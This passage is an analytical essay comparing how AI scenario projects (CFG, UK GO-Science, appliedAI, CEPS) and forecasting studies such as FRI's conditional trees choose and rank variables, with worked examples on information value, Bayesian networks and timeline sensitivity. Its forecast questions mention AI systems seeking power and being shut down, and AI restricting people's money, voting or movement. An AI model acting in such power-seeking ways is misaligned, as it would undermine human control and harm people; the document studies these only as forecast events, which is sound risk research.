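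In the last step, the team relied more on judgement than on rules to group the remaining combinations into about ten storylines. They asked whether changing a variable would change what a policymaker should do. They say the process determined the number of storylines, but also that they expected about ten to suit readers and wanted no more than that.

### Different variables in the finished scenarios

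CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. It arranges them by two variables, neither of which is among the nine. These are pace (whether automated research drives rapid growth in capabilities or progress plateaus) and concentration (whether one actor dominates advanced AI or several compete).

Pace and concentration are broader versions of variables on the list. Pace is close to automated research, and concentration overlaps with the clear front-runner, the US lead and open-weight models. They may well be the easiest way to explain the scenarios to a busy reader. But the project didn't choose them by comparing how much each variable influences AI, so its choice isn't evidence that these two shape AI most.

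Several of the upstream variables that the team had removed from the grid also returned once it started writing, because the stories needed causes. In CFG's Plateau scenario, a data wall limits progress and an economic downturn dries up investment. Another ending includes an invasion of Taiwan that disrupts supply chains. The scenarios also specify compute growth, with the largest training run growing at a base rate of 2.5 times a year in Plateau and 3.5 times a year in the fastest scenario.

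Outside experts mostly influenced the stories rather than the list of variables. CFG assembled a group of 20 from academia, civil society and government, and excluded people directly affiliated with industry to avoid commercial interests. The group received the first draft in September 2024, after the team had built the scenarios, and discussed it in November. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but after the feedback it wrote two endings, a war and a lasting standoff.

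The team decided against giving the scenarios likelihoods because it wanted to direct attention to the decisions that lead to each future. It still judged likelihood when pruning, since discarding a combination as implausible amounts to giving it a very low probability. The team says it also left out combinations with harmless open-weight models, but because misuse matters more to policy, "not because it is unlikely". Readers therefore can't infer how probable something is from the number of scenarios in which it happens.

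### Two editions of the UK government's scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has developed two sets of AI scenarios, so we can see what one team changed. It developed the first set in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes consulting more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government through workshops and peer review.

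The team looked for "critical uncertainties", factors that are both important to AI's future and highly uncertain. Desk research and workshops produced 27 candidates, which the team grouped into five. Taking the two extremes of each group gave 32 combinations. The team checked every extreme against every other and removed the combinations whose extremes didn't fit together, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five combinations they found most diverse and interesting.

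Choosing only uncertain variables excludes influential ones whose direction seems clear. GO-Science listed such variables separately. It expected frontier models to keep improving and a few companies to stay at or near the frontier, and it treated both trends as background to all five scenarios. These trends resemble Godet's heavy trends, which can have a strong influence without creating different futures.

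Regulation by the UK government is missing from the list for another reason. The scenarios are meant for testing British policies, so the writers assumed that the government introduces none. This makes sense for their purpose, but the omission doesn't show that regulation has little influence.

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, kept the framework and rewrote the evidence. Thirteen departments and other government bodies took part in workshops, and 16 outside experts advised or reviewed drafts, including one from Google DeepMind and one from IBM. In response to the reviewers, the team made these changes:

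| 2023 | June 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Capability | Gained the limits on compute and data, which relate more directly to capability |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Distribution and model access | Lost those limits |
| Safety | Security | New name, and a different scope |
| Level and distribution of use | Adoption | Lost the effects on jobs |
| – | Labour displacement | Split from adoption, so that how widely people use AI isn't confused with how it affects jobs |
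| Geopolitical context | Global cooperation | New name |

The change from safety to security altered the variable's definition as well as its name. In 2023, safety partly meant that models followed widely accepted social values and avoided biased decisions, and misuse came under a different variable, level of use. The 2026 definition drops bias and includes misuse, covering whether systems act as intended, stay under human control and resist malicious use. The two editions' scores for safety and security therefore partly measure different things.

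Moving the limits on compute also fixed a problem with the earlier axes. The 2023 axes paired scarce chips and data with control by big technology companies, and open access with lower investment and lower compute needs. GO-Science reports that open-weight models now come close to the best closed ones, yet the largest technology firms' capital spending more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Separating the limits from ownership lets the scenarios represent this combination.

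The new axis still combines two things that can vary independently. Its lowest score means both that a few companies monopolise the frontier and that closed models far outperform open ones. The evidence in the same report shows a concentrated frontier with open models not far behind, which fits neither end of the axis.

GO-Science had a good reason to include labour displacement among its six uncertainties, because its readers need to plan for unemployment. But displacement is an odd choice if the aim is to list what shapes AI. In GO-Science's notes on how the uncertainties relate, displacement depends on capability, security and adoption, and nothing depends on it. That would make it a result variable in structural analysis. The Centre for Future Generations removed job losses from its own list for much the same reason.

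The notes may also leave out some of displacement's influence. In one scenario, displacement leads to mass protests and makes AI the decisive political issue, which would presumably affect how people adopt AI and how governments treat it. Separating displacement from adoption was also useful because it allowed a new scenario, Augmented Growth, in which adoption is high and displacement is low.

The right choice of variables depends on who uses the scenarios. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted them, it stopped treating capability as a variable and assumed that AI would be highly capable. GO-Science explains that the question for the health service was how to deploy advanced AI, not whether it would exist. Capability may have as much influence as before, but it no longer distinguishes the futures the department wants to compare.

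### Two other European projects

appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* looks only three years ahead and asks how fast AI capabilities will improve. It accepts a variable, or "driver", if it is highly uncertain, affects the speed of progress and leaves signs that people can track. Four met all three conditions: new architectures and training methods, the autonomy of AI agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics.

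Compute failed the test because its supply is not uncertain enough. Decisions already made will largely determine it over three years, so the institute treats it as a condition common to every future. The report still describes progress as dependent on access to large-scale compute. Regulation failed because the institute thinks it affects how people use AI but not how capable AI becomes.

Unlike the other projects, appliedAI Institute's assigns probabilities to its futures: 5% for a plateau, 50% for progress at the current pace and 45% for acceleration. The institute calls them a decision aid that reflects its current best judgement. Although it left compute out of its four drivers, compute still plays a part in these estimates, because the institute's discussion of architectures cites planned data centres as a reason to expect better models.

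*Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop run by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. The researchers chose four drivers by desk research before the workshop: whether countries coordinate the governance of AI, whether markets or governments direct research, how fast AI improves, and whether it replaces workers or assists them. Twenty-one experts then filled in scenarios for 2045, without saying which was most likely or most desirable.

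The experts came close to ranking the drivers by influence when they voted on which technological future was most likely to follow from each political one. The votes mostly connected market-led research with fast progress and automation, and government-led research with slower progress and AI that assists workers. The organisers concluded that two of the four drivers could in effect be reduced to a third, the direction of research. In structural analysis terms, the experts treated the direction of research as a determinant.

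That result is useful, but a minority of the experts thought that governments could also achieve rapid progress if they pooled their resources. The organisers describe the links as causal and not probabilistic, but asking which future is "most likely" to follow from another still calls for a conditional probability, even without a number.

For their final two scenarios, Aires Gomes and colleagues deliberately reversed the obvious pairing of governance with the other drivers, to avoid ending up with one utopia and one dystopia. They matched coordination between countries with market-led automation, and fragmentation with slower, human-centred progress. The scenarios are probably more interesting as a result, but no one can use them to judge the effects of coordination.

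| Project | Compute supply | Regulation | Rivalry between states | Likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | Removed as upstream | Only as an international agreement | Its own variable | None |
| GO-Science | Part of capability | UK policy excluded | Part of global cooperation | Out of scope |
| appliedAI Institute | Same in every future | Excluded | Not a driver | 5%, 50% and 45% |
| Aires Gomes and colleagues | One possible limit on progress | Part of global governance | Part of global governance | Not requested |

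None of the four projects gives compute supply its own variable, but not because any team thought it unimportant. Counting how often each variable appears in AI scenarios would therefore badly understate the importance of compute.

The projects agree in places, but they aren't independent of one another. Two experts advised both the Centre for Future Generations and the 2026 UK team, and a member of the Centre took part in the CEPS workshop. The Centre also saw the first British scenarios as support for its choice of method.

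### Checking the choices against events

CFG's variables are easier to check than those of the other projects because most have a threshold. The table shows where each one stood by early October 2026, as far as the evidence allows.

| State | Evidence | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| More than a billion weekly users (removed as downstream) | OpenAI's own count has passed a billion | Yes |
| Threefold speed-up of AI research | Anthropic's September 2026 system card did not show one | Not shown |
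| Human-level scores on tests of AI agents | Below human level on two named tests in February 2026 | Not in February |
| Open-weight model above 10²⁷ operations | Open models are close in capability, but that doesn't reveal their training compute | Unclear |
| US lead of less than a year | Chinese models have been close behind since January 2025 | Probably |
| One developer a year ahead | Leading developers closely matched | No, as of June 2026 |
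| Government projects to win an AI race | Strong national programmes, but their aims are open to interpretation | Depends on the reading |

The user figure is the clearest case. GO-Science puts ChatGPT at 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI has since counted more than a billion. These counts may include some people twice, but the threshold covers every AI system, so users of other products offset at least part of any overcount.

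The project called uptake downstream because it reasoned that the number of users depends on what AI can do. Reaching the threshold doesn't show that this was wrong, since better models may well have attracted the billion users. Challenging the label would require evidence that uptake changes other variables. It plausibly could, because users bring in revenue, which pays for chips and further research. Revenue, users and investment have all grown together, but they would also have done so if better models had caused all three.

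The threefold speed-up is harder to assess. appliedAI Institute reports that an AI tool writes about 90% of Anthropic's code, but that figure doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 60% of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole process would then take 46% of the original time, making it only about 2.2 times faster. One company's system card also doesn't rule out a larger gain elsewhere, and the definition counts a capability even if nobody has deployed it.

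For useful agents, the definition names two tests, GAIA and WebArena. In February 2026, appliedAI Institute listed the best AI scores as about 75% on GAIA (compared with 92% for people) and 74% on WebArena (compared with roughly 85% for people). Developers have released stronger models since then, so the gap may have closed.

The variable for open-weight models has a threshold of 10²⁷ training operations, so it would remain "no" if a developer released a dangerous model trained with far fewer. The project chose this variable because open-weight models make misuse more likely, but misuse depends on what a model can do. GO-Science cites 2025 research which found that open-weight models matched closed ones after about three months. It also notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system in January 2025 that it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs.

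The Centre's team ruled out strategic rivalry without a demonstrated threefold speed-up, and rivalry between the US and China is the most difficult case for that rule. GO-Science wrote in June 2026 that rising capabilities were already driving arms-race dynamics, and described state-led self-reliance in China and an American policy of global leadership through private innovation, data centres and defence. If those programmes count as strategic rivalry, the world may already be in the combination that the team ruled out. If the definition requires something closer to a wartime project, the rule may still hold.

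None of this measures a variable's influence, because observing one outcome doesn't reveal what a different outcome would have changed. If China never blockades Taiwan, the variable will stay at "no", but a blockade would still have been disruptive. An outcome can also occur when expected and affect nothing else.

Checking variables against events is better at showing whether their states still describe possible futures. One of the Centre's original variables, the result of the 2024 US presidential election, had only one possible state left before the project finished. In the British scenarios, the lowest level of capability in 2023 was a system limited to "call and response" under human supervision. By 2026, AI agents were carrying out long tasks with little supervision, so GO-Science had to move the whole scale upwards. Its lowest score now describes systems much more capable than today's.

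The British team reviewed its five uncertainties after three years and broadly kept them. This is weak evidence that it chose well, because such broad variables as "capability" and "global cooperation" were almost certain to stay relevant between 2023 and 2026. The Centre's narrower definitions have become outdated faster, but readers can tell which ones are outdated and argue about why.

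## What do probabilistic tools show that an influence ranking cannot?

An influence ranking leaves out how likely each variable is to change, so it is a poor guide to which uncertainties to investigate first. Conditional trees, Bayesian networks and sensitivity analyses of quantitative models all account for likelihood, but they require experts to estimate numbers that are often very hard to judge.

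### Why a weaker effect can matter more

Suppose an analyst puts the probability of a serious AI accident by 2035 at 0.20 and has time to investigate only one of two earlier events. Event X has a probability of 0.02 and would raise the accident's probability to 0.90. Event Y has a probability of 0.50, and the accident's probability would rise to 0.35 if Y happened and fall to 0.05 if it did not.

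The effect of X's absence follows from the other numbers, because the 0.20 must be the weighted average of the cases with and without X:

P(accident given no X) = (0.20 − 0.02 × 0.90) / 0.98 ≈ 0.186

The expected shift is the size of each possible change in the estimate, weighted by its probability:

X: 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.014 ≈ 0.028

Y: 0.50 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.15

Finding out about Y would move the estimate more than five times as far on average as finding out about X, even though X has a much larger effect when it happens. An influence matrix might score X at 3 and Y at 1, so the analyst would wrongly investigate X.

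Which question is better depends on how likely X is. The expected upward and downward shifts in the accident's probability must balance, so X's expected shift is 2 × P(X) × 0.70. If the accident's overall probability stays at 0.20, X becomes the better question once its own probability exceeds about 11%, but no influence score would change at that point.

### What conditional trees found

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), applied this idea to AI. The final outcome was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of short-term forecasting. Each estimated the probability of extinction and named earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would change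 the estimate a lot. A conditional tree arranges such events by date and gives a probability for each branch. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions.

Eight superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction at 1% or less, and 11 more worried experts then rated a selection of the questions. For each one they estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. McCaslin and colleagues calculated the value of information (VOI) from these answers. With U for extinction and C for the earlier event, the formula is

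VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D measures how far a new probability q is from the old one p. The researchers divided each result by the highest value possible for that person, which is the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen. This gives the share of the person's uncertainty that an answer would remove on average. In the invented example, the share is 4.7% for X and 15.5% for Y. Y's lead is smaller than before because this measure gives extra weight to large shifts.

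The table shows some of the results. The multiplier is the average factor by which the event would change a person's estimate of extinction.

| Event | Superforecasters: probability, multiplier, uncertainty removed | Experts: probability, multiplier, uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting or moving freely | 16%, 13, 3.55% | 37%, 1.9, 1.26% |
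| By 2030, an AI arms race without a clear leader | 39%, 1.0, 0.26% | 38%, 1.1, 0.37% |
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 6%, 23, 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 38%, 2.4, 1.59% | 54%, 1.4, 3.00% |
| By 2070, high spending on compute, while alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention to safety | 38%, 1.3, 0.54% | 19%, 4.2, 10.19% |
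| By 2070, no AGI that is demonstrably aligned | 34%, 0.8, 0.37% | 46%, 1.5, 14.71% |

The experts and the superforecasters both ranked the loss of access to money, voting or movement first among the events for 2030. The experts found the absence of aligned AGI by 2070 the most informative event of all. It would make them more worried, but it would make the superforecasters slightly less worried on average, perhaps because a world without aligned AGI by then might have no AGI at all.

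Rivalry between states tends to rank high in the influence studies, but here an arms race would hardly change either group's estimate. This doesn't show that rivalry has little influence, because the question counts two different situations as an arms race: high AI spending by both the American and Chinese governments with little collaboration between them, or very high private investment with no dominant company. Neither is much evidence of how hostile the two governments are. The compute question has a similar problem, because its conditions about safety could explain its high score among experts.

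FRI's questions about 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms, a statistically significant difference. Its questions about later dates were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance. The platform questions were fairly easy to beat, since people on those platforms choose questions that interest them rather than ones that would change their minds about extinction.

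The order of FRI's own questions is much less certain. Within each group and period, no difference between two questions was statistically significant. The superforecasters' top question for 2030 ranks first mostly because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5% probability but would raise the estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question would remove 25% of that person's uncertainty, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. It scores so highly because this forecaster considered extinction even less likely than the event, and half of the 0.1% probability of extinction involved the event.

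McCaslin and colleagues tested how much such answers matter by repeatedly resampling the forecasters and counting how often each question scored higher than the others. Among the superforecasters' later questions, the power-seeking question scored higher in 87% of these comparisons and the million-deaths question in only 67%, although the million-deaths question had an average score four times as high. A team with an influence matrix from each expert could use the same test to check whether its top variable depends on one person's answers.

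Seven of the superforecasters also judged combinations of four events, which an influence matrix doesn't cover. If all four happened, their average estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times as high as before, and if none happened, it would be 0.3 times as high. The multiplier for the million deaths alone was higher, at 23, but it is an average of individual multipliers, which one extreme answer can dominate, whereas the 10.7 compares the group's average estimates.

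In August 2024, Metaculus opened ten questions from the project to public forecasting (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, part of a thesis on modelling AI risk, includes a screenshot of such forecasts, with much higher probabilities than FRI's groups gave. The public forecast was 95% for the shutdown of a power-seeking system and 80% for revenue from deep learning doubling every two years until 2030. FRI's superforecasters had put the probability of that revenue growth at 33%, and its experts at 17%.

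A question becomes less informative as its answer becomes more obvious. If someone thinks an event is 95% likely and it happens, they can raise their estimate of extinction by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. They could be greatly surprised only if the event didn't happen. A ranking by information value therefore goes out of date as opinion shifts, even if the variables still affect one another in the same way.

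*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes another FRI project, in which 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk worked together. McCaslin and colleagues report a similar pattern in both projects. Less worried participants found concrete harms most informative, while more worried ones gave more weight to capabilities and alignment. Eight superforecasters took part in both projects, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

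### Bayesian networks and the difference between evidence and effects

A conditional tree is a simple kind of Bayesian network. In a full network, arrows connect each variable to the ones that directly depend on it. Each variable also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the variables pointing to it, which the formula below calls its parents. The probability of a whole scenario is the product of the matching entries:

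P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ given the parents of xᵢ)

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) presents a large map of this sort for catastrophic AI risk. The team started from a diagram of disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah and extended it using published work and conversations with experts. The map has 26 main factors, each with its own sub-model, and the software can take probability estimates. When the team began publishing the map, its plan to get those estimates from experts was still at an early stage. Without them, a reader can trace which claims depend on which, but can't rank the claims by how much they change the risk.

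Building such models by hand is slow. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reports that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith spent months on a model of power-seeking AI with only six premises. The thesis proposes AMTAIR, a successor to MTAIR that would extract networks from written arguments automatically. The probabilities would still be only as good as the judgements in those texts.

A three-variable example shows what a completed network can do. The numbers are invented.

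| Rivalry | Regulation | Probability of this combination | Probability of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strict | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| High | Light | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Low | Strict | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Low | Light | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The overall probability of an incident is 0.30. If an analyst learns that regulation is strict, only the first and third rows remain possible, and the probability falls to (0.03 + 0.03) / 0.40, or 0.15. But if governments impose strict rules while rivalry remains equally likely to be high or low, the probability falls only to 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.20. Learning that rules are strict lowers the probability more than imposing them does, because finding strict rules already in place is also a sign that rivalry is low.

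An influence matrix is meant to record only the effect of the policy, so it can't show how much an analyst would learn from news of it. An influence ranking could therefore mislead someone looking for an early warning. In their study of conditional trees, McCaslin and colleagues didn't require an event to cause or prevent extinction, only to change people's estimates, so a high score doesn't necessarily identify a way to change the outcome.

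The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form loops, a restriction that influence matrices don't have. In the six-variable example used earlier, geopolitics and regulation act on each other. An analyst would have to delete one of those two arrows or make a copy of every variable for each year, so that regulation in 2027 affects geopolitics in 2028. The copies add the timing that MICMAC lacks, but the analyst has to make many more judgements.

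Projecting the six-variable example one year ahead takes 36 probabilities if each variable has two states, even if no variable depends on its own earlier state. Geopolitics alone needs 16, one for each combination of the four variables that act on it. With three states per variable, the total rises to 264. An expert would have to estimate how likely relations are to worsen if research is fast, regulation is strict, incidents are rare and the public is hostile, and repeat this for every other combination.

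Simplifying the network also has a drawback. Koessler and Schuett discuss fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes, and event trees, which follow its consequences. They think these tools alone may be too simple for catastrophic AI risks, which involve interacting technical, economic, political and social factors. The same objection applies to a conditional tree with three or four events.

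### Testing a timeline model

Timeline models calculate when AI will reach some level of capability. Sarma and colleagues describe a common type that extrapolates trends in processing power, hardware investment and the compute used for training. Experts supply a plausible range for each input. A sensitivity analysis then varies the inputs within those ranges and ranks them by how far each one moves the date.

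The following model is an illustration with invented values. Suppose AI agents can complete tasks that take a person *h* hours, and this length doubles every *d* years. The time until they can complete tasks of *H* hours is

T = d × log₂(H / h)

If *h* is 16 hours, *H* is 2,000 hours (about a working year) and *d* is half a year, the answer is 3.5 years. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

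| Input | Central value | Range | Years until the target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 6 months | 4 to 12 months | 2.3 to 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Task length required | 2,000 hours | 200 to 20,000 hours | 1.8 to 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Current task length | 16 hours | 32 to 8 hours | 3.0 to 4.0 | 1.0 |

Doubling time ranks first, and the analyst can say by how many years, which an influence ranking can't show. The order depends on both the formula and how much people know about each variable. If better measurements narrowed the doubling time to between five and seven months, varying it within that range would move the date by only 1.2 years, and the required task length would rank first.

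Changing one input at a time misses interactions between inputs. A doubling time of 12 months delays the target by 3.5 years, and a requirement of 20,000 hours delays it by 1.7 years. Together they delay it by 6.8 years, more than the sum, because slower doubling matters more when more doublings are needed. Analysts can account for these interactions by drawing all the inputs at random from their ranges many times and calculating how much of the variation in the date each one explains.

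None of this tests the formula. The model assumes a constant doubling time, so no choice of inputs could reproduce a sharp slowdown after a few years. Regulation, rivalry and chip shortages are not variables in the formula and could affect the date only through the doubling time. Structural analysis is better at catching such omissions.

Sarma and colleagues found that influential AI timeline models lack independent validation. They call for transparent sensitivity analyses and for systematically comparing the models' predictions with actual outcomes. The comparison is important because a model can respond sensibly to every change in its inputs and still predict the wrong date.

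### How far the forecasts differ

The required task length in the example is a choice of definition, and real forecasts are just as sensitive to definitions. According to Sarma and colleagues, as of early 2026 the central estimates of prediction markets and compute-based models for AGI were in the 2030s. Some forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI companies, expected it within one to four years. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

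The two medians in the 2023 survey are 69 years apart, although a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. The second definition also requires companies to use the machines, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Wording can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The medians were also 13 and 48 years earlier than in a 2022 survey, so the 2023 results are probably a poor guide to what researchers think now.

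Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In the conditional trees study, both groups considered the same definition of extinction, yet the experts' average was 16.8% and the superforecasters' was 0.25%, a ratio of 67. This shows that agreeing on a definition may resolve very little of a disagreement. The ratio doesn't measure how divided forecasters are in general, because FRI chose groups that disagreed.

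The estimates can also be unstable. The superforecasters' average for extinction rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in a follow-up in early 2024 because two of the seven respondents raised their estimates, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. The other five didn't change theirs. If two people can nearly quadruple an average by reconsidering, six experts are too few to justify a figure as precise as 14.71%.

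Conditional probabilities are harder still. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters' first answers often broke the rules of probability by making the earlier event and extinction together more likely than extinction alone. The survey software checked for this error and prompted forecasters to correct it.

Answers can pass the check and still be inaccurate. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well people make conditional forecasts, and that most research on forecasting accuracy covers two years or less. They suggest asking the forecasters again once the 2030 questions have answers, to see whether they change their estimates as they said they would. That would test whether people can predict their own reactions, but not whether those reactions are correct.

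Koessler and Schuett recommend that AI companies use several techniques that deal with likelihood. They strongly recommend the Delphi technique and risk matrices, but only "encourage" cross-impact analysis. They mean the probabilistic kind of cross-impact analysis, since they describe it as combining a causal map with expert forecasts of likelihood. Risk matrices compare risks by likelihood and severity, neither of which an influence ranking measures. Koessler and Schuett also advise companies to use several techniques together and to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

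### Ranking first and quantifying later

One compromise is to rank the variables quickly and then ask for probabilities only for those at the top. FRI did something similar with its 75 questions. Rating them all in full, at 20 minutes per question, would have taken each forecaster 25 hours. Instead, forecasters judged each question for about a minute and then rated the best 13 in full, which took about five and a half hours.

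That quick first round eliminated the question about AI killing over a million people. The researchers later restored it, and it then had the highest average score of any question the superforecasters rated, at 6.3%. The quick judgements had valued it about as highly, at 6.8%. It probably dropped out less because of haste than because the researchers ranked questions by the median, which one person's extreme answer barely affects.

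In other cases the judgements themselves changed. Every superforecaster initially gave the question about deep learning revenue a value of zero, but it later ranked second among their questions for 2030. The experts were too busy for the first round, so five colleagues who knew their views stood in for them. For 2030, the questions the colleagues favoured tended to be those the experts found least informative. The colleagues did moderately well on the later questions. Only four to six experts answered each question, so some of the mismatch may be due to chance.

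An influence ranking might do worse as a first step because it doesn't measure information value. It would tend to keep events like X in the invented example and drop events like Y. A team could reduce this problem by asking experts for each variable's influence and a rough probability that it will change before dropping any variables.

Dropping the wrong variable can also distort the results for the variables that remain. Suppose a team drops rivalry from the three-variable network. It would find that the probability of an incident is 0.15 under strict regulation and 0.40 under light regulation, and might conclude that strict regulation reduces the risk by 25 percentage points. The true effect in the example is 15 points, from 0.35 to 0.20. The other 10 points arise because rivalry makes strict regulation less likely and incidents more likely.

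Dropping regulation instead would do less damage. The probability of an incident is 0.46 when rivalry is high and 0.14 when it is low, and both figures already include rivalry's effect through regulation. The team would overlook a possible policy but wouldn't misjudge rivalry. Omitting a variable therefore does more damage when it affects two or more of the variables the team keeps.

The influence matrix can help to find them. A team that kept only the top three variables in the six-variable example would be left with AI research, incidents and regulation. Geopolitics ranks fifth, but it affects regulation directly and AI research through compute. In an arms race, governments might both relax regulation and acquire more chips. Without geopolitics in the model, the team would see light regulation alongside fast research and might attribute all the speed to light regulation. Before dropping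 a variable, the team should therefore trace the paths from it to the remaining variables, including paths through other dropped variables.

*Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces another approach, which Gruetzemacher proposed in 2022. Analysts start with a large Bayesian network, remove the least relevant variables and turn the most important chains of events into conditional trees. They then expand the best tree into a network again by adding variables that affect its events. This last step can restore a variable that was wrongly removed, but the analysts need a rough version of the large network to begin with.

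FRI used a simpler safeguard, carrying two randomly chosen questions from the bottom half of the first round into the main survey. One of them, about AI systems buying goods and services on their own, ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030. The two questions together took each superforecaster about 40 minutes, and without them the researchers would have had much less reason to doubt the first round.

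## What can a decision-maker do with an influence ranking?

An influence ranking can help a government choose what to research, what to monitor, which variables to vary in scenarios and where to intervene. Each use needs a further premise that the influence matrix doesn't contain.

| Use | Further premise | When a top-ranked variable would be a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Research | People are unsure about the variable, and an answer could arrive in time to change a decision | Experts already agree on how it behaves |
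| Monitoring | The variable gives visible signs early enough for someone to respond | It changes in secret |
| Scenarios | It could take different states within the period, and those states call for different decisions | Past investment has already settled its course |
| Intervention | The decision-maker can change it in a known direction, by enough to matter and at an acceptable cost | Only another country's government can change it |

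The premise for research is the one behind information value.

Arcade and colleagues compare monitoring to an instrument panel, which can't display everything. They would constantly monitor the most influential variables and update the analysis periodically, because the network of influences may change. That is a sensible default, but a secret national AI project could be very influential and leave few direct signs. Unusual chip purchases might reveal it sooner than direct monitoring would.

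When building scenarios, Arcade and colleagues extrapolate the key variables whose course is largely set, and combine alternative states only for those that depend on what actors decide. *La caja de herramientas de la prospectiva estratégica*, a Spanish-language handbook from Godet's school, recommends four to six key hypotheses, because two are too few and people lose track of the combinations when there are more than six.

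Analysts also need to vary the chosen variables together. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Hua and Belfield of how well the EU could enforce its competition law as AI develops. Their five variables gave 486 combinations, so they mostly assessed the law against one variable at a time. This kept the work manageable but missed cases where the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, someone who would normally want AGI to arrive later might prefer it sooner if it turned out to be easy to align.

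### Why influence isn't the effect of an intervention

In the four-variable example, rivalry had the highest row sum, 6. This total adds up experts' beliefs about links, without signs, measurable sizes or costs, so a government can't use it to calculate what it would gain by reducing rivalry by one step.

Suppose a country expects 20 serious AI incidents a year. Reducing rivalry from high to moderate would prevent six of them, and mandatory safety tests would prevent two. Experts might reasonably score the effect of rivalry on incidents as 3 and the effect of testing as 1. But a diplomatic effort with a 5% chance of reducing rivalry would prevent an average of 0.3 incidents a year, while a testing law that costs the same and has an 80% chance of working would prevent 1.6. The law would prevent more than five times as many incidents for the same money, even though testing's score is a third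 of rivalry's.

A row sum also gives equal weight to every affected variable. *On the validity of the centrality hypothesis in cross-sectional between-subject networks* raises a similar objection in psychiatry, where researchers draw networks of symptoms and often treat the best-connected ones as the most important. Suicidality and insomnia are both symptoms of depression, but they have very different clinical meanings. A government that mainly wants to prevent AI incidents should look at the incidents column, not the row sums.

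Statisticians define the effect of an intervention by comparing two cases in which someone sets a variable from outside. If Z is that variable and Y is the outcome, the average causal effect is

E[Y | do(Z = z + 1)] − E[Y | do(Z = z)]

E means the average, and "do" means that someone fixes Z, which cuts it off from whatever normally determines it.

Dablander and Hinne (2019), in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, tested whether a variable's centrality in a network, meaning how well connected it is, indicates its causal influence. They generated data from random systems whose causal links they knew, used the data to estimate which variables were connected, and ranked the variables by five measures of centrality. Over 500 repetitions of each set-up, most of the measures correlated only weakly with true causal influence. In one ten-variable example, which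 they describe as typical, the rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The result doesn't carry over directly to influence matrices. The estimated networks had no arrows, so part of the error came from not knowing which variable was the cause, whereas an influence matrix gives the direction of every link. The exception in the study was eigenvector centrality, which scores a variable higher if it is linked to well-connected variables. MICMAC's settled order also comes from an eigenvector, so it resembles the measure that did best. But Dablander and Hinne's systems had no feedback loops, and MICMAC relies heavily on loops.

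Loops matter when a decision-maker fixes the value of a variable. If a government sets the level of regulation and holds it there, incidents and public opinion can no longer change it, but MICMAC still counts the paths that return to regulation and continue from there. The following illustrative calculation for the six-variable example leaves out every path that returns to its starting variable.

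| Variable | All paths of length 5 (rank) | Paths that never return (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 61 (1) | 10 (joint 4) |
| Incidents | 56 (2) | 37 (1) |
| Regulation | 45 (3) | 10 (joint 4) |
| Public opinion | 38 (4) | 24 (2) |
| Geopolitics | 34 (5) | 6 (6) |
| Compute | 28 (6) | 19 (3) |

AI research falls from first place to joint fourth because 51 of its 61 paths pass through AI research again. This doesn't make it a bad place to intervene, because the remaining paths still have no size or sign, and a one-off push, such as a single research grant, would leave the feedback in place. But the order depends on whether a government pushes a variable once or holds it fixed, and the usual ranking doesn't distinguish between the two.

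Incidents now rank first, but a government cannot directly set the number of incidents. It has to act through another variable, such as regulation, which ranks much lower.

### Influential variables as levers

Godet's school treats influential variables as possible levers. Arcade and colleagues write that these variables can act on the system to the extent that people can control them. Influential variables that people can't control mostly keep the system on its existing course.

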